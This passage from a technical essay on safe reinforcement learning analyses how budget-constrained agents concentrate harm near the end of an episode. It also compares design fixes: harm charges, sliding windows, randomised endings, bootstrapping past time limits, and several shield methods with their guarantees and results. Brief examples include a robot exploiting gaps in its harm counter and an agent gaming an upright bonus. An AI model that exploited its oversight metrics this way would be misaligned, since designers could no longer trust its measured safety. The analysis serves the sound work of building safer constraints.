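More training runs help up to a point. Tomilin and colleagues did 20 runs per method and found that the 95% interval around the average score shrank from about 90% of the average with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, then shrank only slowly. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a narrow interval around the average doesn't mean the agents are alike,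 so the tester should report each policy's violation rate separately. If only one policy will be deployed, its own rate matters most, and the test runs have to come from that policy.

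## Changing the design to reduce late spending and boundary gaming

If the optimal agent spends late too, more training won't help, and the designer has to change the limit, the task or what the agent sees. Each change removes a particular cause, but most reduce the agent's reward or weaken a guarantee. The table shows five changes for the courier with one unit of budget and five rounds a day.

| Change | Lowest saving accepted, from the first round to the last | Days with a shortcut | Average time saved per day |
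|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.742, falling to 0 | 100% | 0.775 |
| Charge of 0.3 per shortcut | 0.752, falling to 0.3 | 94% | 0.766 |
| Charge of 0.8 per shortcut | 0.861, falling to 0.8 | 60% | 0.550 |
| Clock hidden | 0.585 throughout | 93% | 0.738 |
| 20% chance that the day ends after each round | 0.5 throughout | 83% | 0.625 |
| Trained as if work continued after round five | 0.868 throughout | 51% | 0.475 |

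(The time saved doesn't include the charge.)

### Charging for harm within the budget

If every unit of harm carries a charge, even within the budget, the courier takes a shortcut only when it saves enough time to cover the charge. With a charge of 0.3, the courier turns down any saving below 0.3, even in the last round. It loses only about 1% of the time saved, because the shortcuts it gives up are the ones that saved least.

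The courier still becomes less choosy during the day because its chance of a better offer still shrinks. Only a charge close to the value of the best offers makes it almost equally choosy in every round, and a charge of 0.8 reduces the time saved by 29%.

The designer also has to decide how much reward a unit of harm is worth, which the budget was meant to avoid. But a rough estimate is enough, because the budget still caps total harm if the charge is too low. A threshold such as "no trip through the square for a saving below 0.3" is also easier to choose than a full exchange rate. Even a tiny charge gives a Sauté agent a reason to avoid pointless harm.

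However, a charge gives the agent more reason to exploit gaps in the counting. The warehouse robot gained by nudging its pallet whenever a recorded unit of harm was worth more than 0.11 in reward, and a charge of 0.3 makes that always true. The designer should therefore repair the counter first, for example by adding up small impacts as well as large ones. This makes the counter more sensitive to noise. A sensor that wrongly records 0.05 units at every step would use up a budget of 10 in 200 steps.

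### Discounting and resets

If the agent postpones harm because later harm uses less of the budget, the designer can stop discounting the safety cost. A task without an end then needs a different limit, such as a maximum rate of harm or a cap on the harm in any hour. The designer may also lose a formal guarantee, because two of the shields described below provide one only for discounted costs.

When the limit concerns whether a violation ever happens, the designer can keep a discount without rewarding delay. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses *eventual discounting*, which applies the discount factor only after a violation. If the agent then stays in a violation state that costs 1 per step, its total cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$ whether the violation came at step 10 or step 10,000. An agent that minimises this cost therefore also minimises its probability of a violation.

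Replacing fixed resets with a sliding window prevents an agent from using two full budgets in quick succession around a reset. In the earlier example, a courier allowed three shortcuts each morning and three each afternoon could make six trips through the square in the half hour around noon. A limit of three in *any* half-day would reduce this to three. However, the agent has to observe when its recent shortcuts happened, and it also has to pass up some of the best opportunities when they occur close together.

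A designer who can't track a window can keep the fixed periods and halve the allowance. Any window as long as one period overlaps at most two periods, so allowing one shortcut per half-day guarantees at most two in any half-day. This is simple but wasteful, because it halves the harm the agent is allowed to cause even when its opportunities are spread out.

A sliding window removes the incentive to spend just before a reset, but not the incentive to spend near the end of the run. Under a limit of two shortcuts in any ten rounds, a unit spent with fewer than ten rounds left won't become available again before the run ends. From then on, the limit works much like an ordinary budget, and the courier should again become less choosy about shortcuts.

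### Hiding or randomising the end

The courier spends late because it knows that few rounds remain. If the day instead ends with a 20% chance after every round, the expected number of further rounds is always the same. Let $V$ be the value of starting a round with one unit. The courier can get $0.8V$ by waiting, so

$$V = \frac{1+(0.8V)^2}{2} = 0.625,$$

and it accepts any saving above 0.5 in every round. Late spending disappears completely. The days still last five rounds on average, but the courier saves 19% less time because it has to be less choosy from the start.

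This works only if the chance of ending stays the same after every round. If the designer instead draws the length evenly from four, five or six rounds, a courier that reaches round six knows that round is the last. A constant chance also makes some days very long, with about one in nine lasting more than ten rounds. Many real tasks end on schedule, and for those the designer can only hide the clock from the agent.

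Hiding the clock reduces the courier's time savings by less than 5%, but the agent may infer the time from other clues. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives the distance a robot has travelled as an example. A network with memory could also count its own steps.

Hiding the time can also disrupt training. Pardo and colleagues compared agents with and without a visible clock on 19 simulated control tasks, and the clock significantly improved performance and stability. Without it, situations that look the same to the agent lead to different future rewards, and the agent learns an inaccurate average. The problem was worst when they didn't discount rewards. Training without a clock then often failed badly, and in the Hopper task the agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. An estimate of undiscounted future harm would have the same problem, so a designer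 who both removes the safety discount and hides the clock may get a poor estimate of the harm still to come.

Hiding the remaining budget is a worse idea. In Sauté's ablation, the agent that couldn't see its remaining budget left much of its allowance unused. Suppose the courier has a strict limit and sees the clock but not its budget, and has no memory of its own shortcuts. If it might take a shortcut in two different rounds, it will sometimes take both and break the limit. It must therefore restrict itself to one round and take any offer there, for an average saving of 0.5. That average is the same for every round, including the last, so hiding the budget could even concentrate the harm at the end.

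A shield can track the budget for the agent. If the budget is a single unit, the courier's policy then does just as well without seeing it, because the shield blocks any further spending the policy proposes once the unit is gone. But with a larger budget, a policy that can't see it can't tell whether it has the full allowance or only one unit left, so it can't ration what remains. To prevent late spending, it is better to hide the clock than the budget, because the agent needs to see the budget to comply.

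### Learning past the end of a training episode

Designers often cut training episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. The agent may then learn habits suited to an ending that won't occur in deployment, where the task continues. *Partial-episode bootstrapping* corrects this by changing how the agent learns from the last step of a shortened episode.

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a state by *bootstrapping*, which means that they add the reward just received to the current estimate for the next state. With $\hat v$ for the estimated value, Pardo and colleagues use the target

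$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task really ended},\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a training time limit.}\end{cases}$$

A common mistake is to use the first line at a time limit too, which trains the agent as if no reward could follow. Suppose the Hopper earns 1 per step as long as it stays upright and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the run continues past the time limit, being upright is worth about 100 in future reward, so a dive that gains one extra point on the last step is a large net loss. If the program treats the time limit as the end, that future reward counts as zero and the dive looks worthwhile.

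With this correction, which takes only a small change to the program, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a separate comparison, a corrected agent trained on 300-step episodes clearly outperformed standard agents, including one trained on 1,000-step episodes. The correction also helped in a task with no natural end, in which a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Pardo and colleagues trained the agent for that task on 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and tested it on 1,000-step episodes.

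None of these agents had a safety budget, but the method extends to agents that do. The estimate $\hat v$ would depend on both the state and the remaining budget, so any budget left over at the time limit would keep its value. If the agent also estimates future safety cost, that estimate should continue past the time limit too, or it would miss the Hopper's fall. The designer should start some training episodes with a nearly empty budget, because bootstrapping is only as accurate as the agent's predictions for the states where episodes stop.

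The correction is wrong when the task really ends. The last row of the table shows a courier trained with it, using a discount factor of 0.99, on a day that does end after five rounds. The courier keeps waiting for a saving above 0.868, lets its unit lapse on half of all days and saves 39% less time than the optimal courier. The correction can also fail in Pardo and colleagues' grid, where the corrected agent always heads for the more valuable of two goals. If the episode really ended after three steps, the agent would often make penalised moves towards a goal it couldn't reach.

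An agent's work can really end before its consequences do, as when a robot finishes its shift by releasing a load that falls a second later. In such cases, a designer could stop counting reward when the work ends but continue counting safety cost. This follows from the logic of the method, though Pardo and colleagues didn't test it.

### A fixed allowance for each step

Another way to keep the agent from saving its budget for the end is to give each step an allowance that can't be carried forward. Goodall and Belardinelli do this for a chance constraint, which limits the probability of ever violating a rule, and they use an automaton to detect violations. The rule could be "never exceed the safety budget", in which case the automaton would count units of harm.

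Their shield combines a policy that pursues the task with a backup policy that learns only to avoid violations. Before the task policy acts at step $t$, the shield estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this risk is below the step's allowance $\epsilon_t$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

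The total risk can't exceed the sum of the allowances if the backup policy starts with no risk of its own. Each approved action, together with any backup actions that follow it, adds less than $\epsilon_t$. The probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon.$$

Splitting a total risk of 0.01 equally over 100 steps allows each step a risk of 0.0001. The bound holds whatever the task policy has learned, if the shield calculates the risks correctly.

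The theorem in *RECREG* has a weaker condition, requiring only that the backup policy's initial risk be below the total $\epsilon$. This isn't quite enough to keep the overall risk within $\epsilon$. Suppose the first step has an unavoidable 0.9% risk. This exceeds the first allowance, so the backup policy acts, and its risk is below the 1% total, as the theorem requires. If the task policy then takes a 0.009% risk at each of the other 99 steps, the shield approves every one, and the overall risk reaches about 1.8%. The designer can fix this by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from $\epsilon$ and dividing only the remainder among the steps.

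The equal split gives up a lot of flexibility. Suppose an agent needs to make one crossing with a risk of 0.005. That is half the total of 0.01 but fifty times the allowance for a single step, so the shield blocks the crossing throughout the run, even if the agent has taken no other risk. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves call the equal split overly conservative in most cases.

One suggestion for runs without an end is to shrink the risk allowance at each step according to $\epsilon_t = 6\epsilon/\big(\pi^2(t+1)^2\big)$, so that the allowances add up to $\epsilon$ over an infinite run. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first step gets about 0.006 and the hundredth gets about 0.0000006. This prevents the agent from saving risk for later, but it leaves a long-running agent with almost no freedom.

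Small allowances are also hard to check. When the shield must learn how the environment behaves, the number of times it must try each action in each state grows as $1/\epsilon'^2$, where $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the allowance. Splitting a risk across 100 steps therefore multiplies that number by about 10,000.

A more flexible version carries unused risk forward. After each step, the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation, then divides the remainder by the probability that the agent survived the step. With a budget of 0.01, a step with an immediate risk of 0.003 leaves $0.007/0.997 \approx 0.00702$. The agent can now make its one risky crossing, but it can also save its budget for the last steps, which makes late spending possible again.

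In four small environments with known probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield earned more reward than an earlier shield that lets the agent distribute its risk among possible next states. In a grid world with coloured zones and bombs, it earned 26.3 compared with 19.0. Its measured safety probability was above the required level in three environments. In the fourth it was 0.951, below the required 0.96 but within the reported error. They attribute the earlier shield's lower rewards to its larger set of choices, which makes training harder, so giving an agent more freedom may not improve it in practice.

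*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends that earlier kind of shield to environments whose probabilities are uncertain. If an action leads to a calm road or a rough road with equal chance, an agent with a risk budget of 1% can assign nothing to the calm road and 2% to the rough one. The shield checks that the average stays within the budget under the worst probabilities that fit the data. The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, and the shield excludes few safe policies once it has enough data. With too little data, the designer can't build it at all. For example, a hundred accident-free trials of an action can't support a limit of 1%. In the experiments, shields built directly from the observed frequencies often broke the limit when data were scarce, while the robust shields stayed within it.

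### Shields that keep enough budget to finish

Fixed allowances do not depend on how much of its budget the agent has left. Three recent shields instead compare the remaining budget with the lowest safety cost the agent can expect over the rest of the run. Let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the expected safety cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as safely as possible, and let $V_C(s)$ be the minimum of $Q_C(s,a)$ over all actions $a$.

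*Beyond Hard Constraints* (March 2026) permits an action only if $Q_C(s,a)$ is no greater than the current budget $\delta$. After the move to $s'$, the new budget is

$$\delta' = V_C(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The first term covers the harm the agent can't avoid from its new position, and the second carries forward any spare budget. In the earlier example, an action leads with equal chance to 8 units of unavoidable harm or to none, so a budget of 5 leaves 1 to spare. Ignoring the discount, the agent then has a budget of 9 in the bad branch and 1 in the good one, or 5 on average.

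The paper proves that every policy that takes only permitted actions keeps its *expected* discounted cost within the limit. The proof assumes that $Q_C$ and $V_C$ are known exactly and that some policy can meet the limit. A single run may still cause far more harm than the limit, as the 9-unit run in the example does.

The discount also makes any spare budget grow while the agent waits, so this shield loosens over time.

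The method learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, so it causes no harm during training. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38 standard simulated tasks, and it earned more reward than all the competing methods on 16 of them. On two tasks, the average was 98% and 99% of the limit, with standard deviations of 72% and 37%, so some individual results must have exceeded the limit. In a simulation based on two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, the trained policy came too close to another vessel in 26% of runs, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88%. The improvement over the captains is modest, since chance alone could shift the rate by two or three percentage points in 300 test runs. A competing method cut close encounters to 11% but never reached the destination.

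Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, let the agent mix risky and safe actions. The agent proposes a probability for each action and a budget to go with it. The shield raises any budget that is below the estimated minimum for its action. If the average is then too high, it mixes in the safest known action until the average fits. Ignoring discounting, suppose the agent has 3 units left, its proposal needs 5 on average and the safest action needs 1. The shield then replaces the proposal with the safest action with probability

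$$\lambda = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

The expected discounted cost stays within the initial budget plus $2\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimated minimum costs. This bound is on the average, so single runs can exceed it. It also applies during training, which is an advantage over methods that become safe only at the end. But with $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 adds 10 units, which doubles a budget of 10, and the extra term grows without limit as $\gamma_c$ approaches 1. The proof that the shield doesn't exclude the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

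Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. In two running tasks with a limit of 10, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In two tasks of driving in a circle with the same limit, it did so after a brief initial period. The two harder tasks, which involved reaching a goal among hazards, had a limit of 5. The shielded agent was safer in these than most of its rivals but earned less reward than two of them, and in one task its cost exceeded the limit once variation between runs was taken into account. Only Sauté stayed safe in both, but it earned almost no reward.

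Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, designed a gentler shield for agents that adapt to a new task from the record of their recent episodes, without further training. Several networks estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest estimate, $\hat Q_C^+$. With $B_t$ for the remaining budget, it multiplies the action's weight by

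$$\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\ \hat Q_C^+ - B_t)\big).$$

An action that fits the budget keeps its full weight. One that would exceed it by 1 unit keeps 37%, and one that would exceed it by 5 units keeps 0.7%. How strict the rule is therefore depends on the unit of measurement. If a designer measures the same harm in tenths of a unit, an excess of 1 becomes 10 and the action is almost impossible.

The shield's guarantee is weak. If the chosen action fits the budget by some margin, at least one candidate action at the next step will fit by the same margin, minus any prediction error. The shield can still choose an action that doesn't fit, so the guarantee does not certify safety over a whole run, as Kwon and colleagues state.

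The shield worked well in most of the tests, which covered 100 new tasks in each of five environments. The table compares the same kind of agent with and without the shield in the three environments with the clearest differences.

| Environment | Reward, without shield | Reward, with shield | Safety cost, without shield | Safety cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
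| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In HalfCheetah, the shield was too cautious, probably because its predictions were least accurate there. In the other two environments, both navigation tasks, the shielded agent initially caused more harm than the unshielded one and became safer only in its second or third episode. It also exceeded some budgets close to zero, where even a small error in the predicted cost matters.

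All three shields aim to stop the agent from spending more than it has, but none needs to stop it from spending everything at the end. The courier can always go the long way, so it never has to spend anything in a later round. A shield of this kind would therefore let it use its last unit in any round, and the courier's thresholds would still fall from 0.742 to 0. If roadworks might force a shortcut later, a strict shield would hold back that unit until the last round and then release it.

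Such a shield can help the agent use its full budget. In the dark room with a budget of about 1 unit, Kwon and colleagues' shielded agent earned a total reward above 40, while the unshielded agent earned less than 10. That is a success by the designer's standard, but the three papers report cost only for whole episodes, so they don't show when in an episode it arose.

A designer who also wants to spread the harm out can add a sliding-window limit and have the shield reject any action that breaks either limit. The shield would then have to check that the agent can finish within both limits. McMahan and Zhu's proof for two budgets shows that this check can be computationally hard when no harmless action is available.
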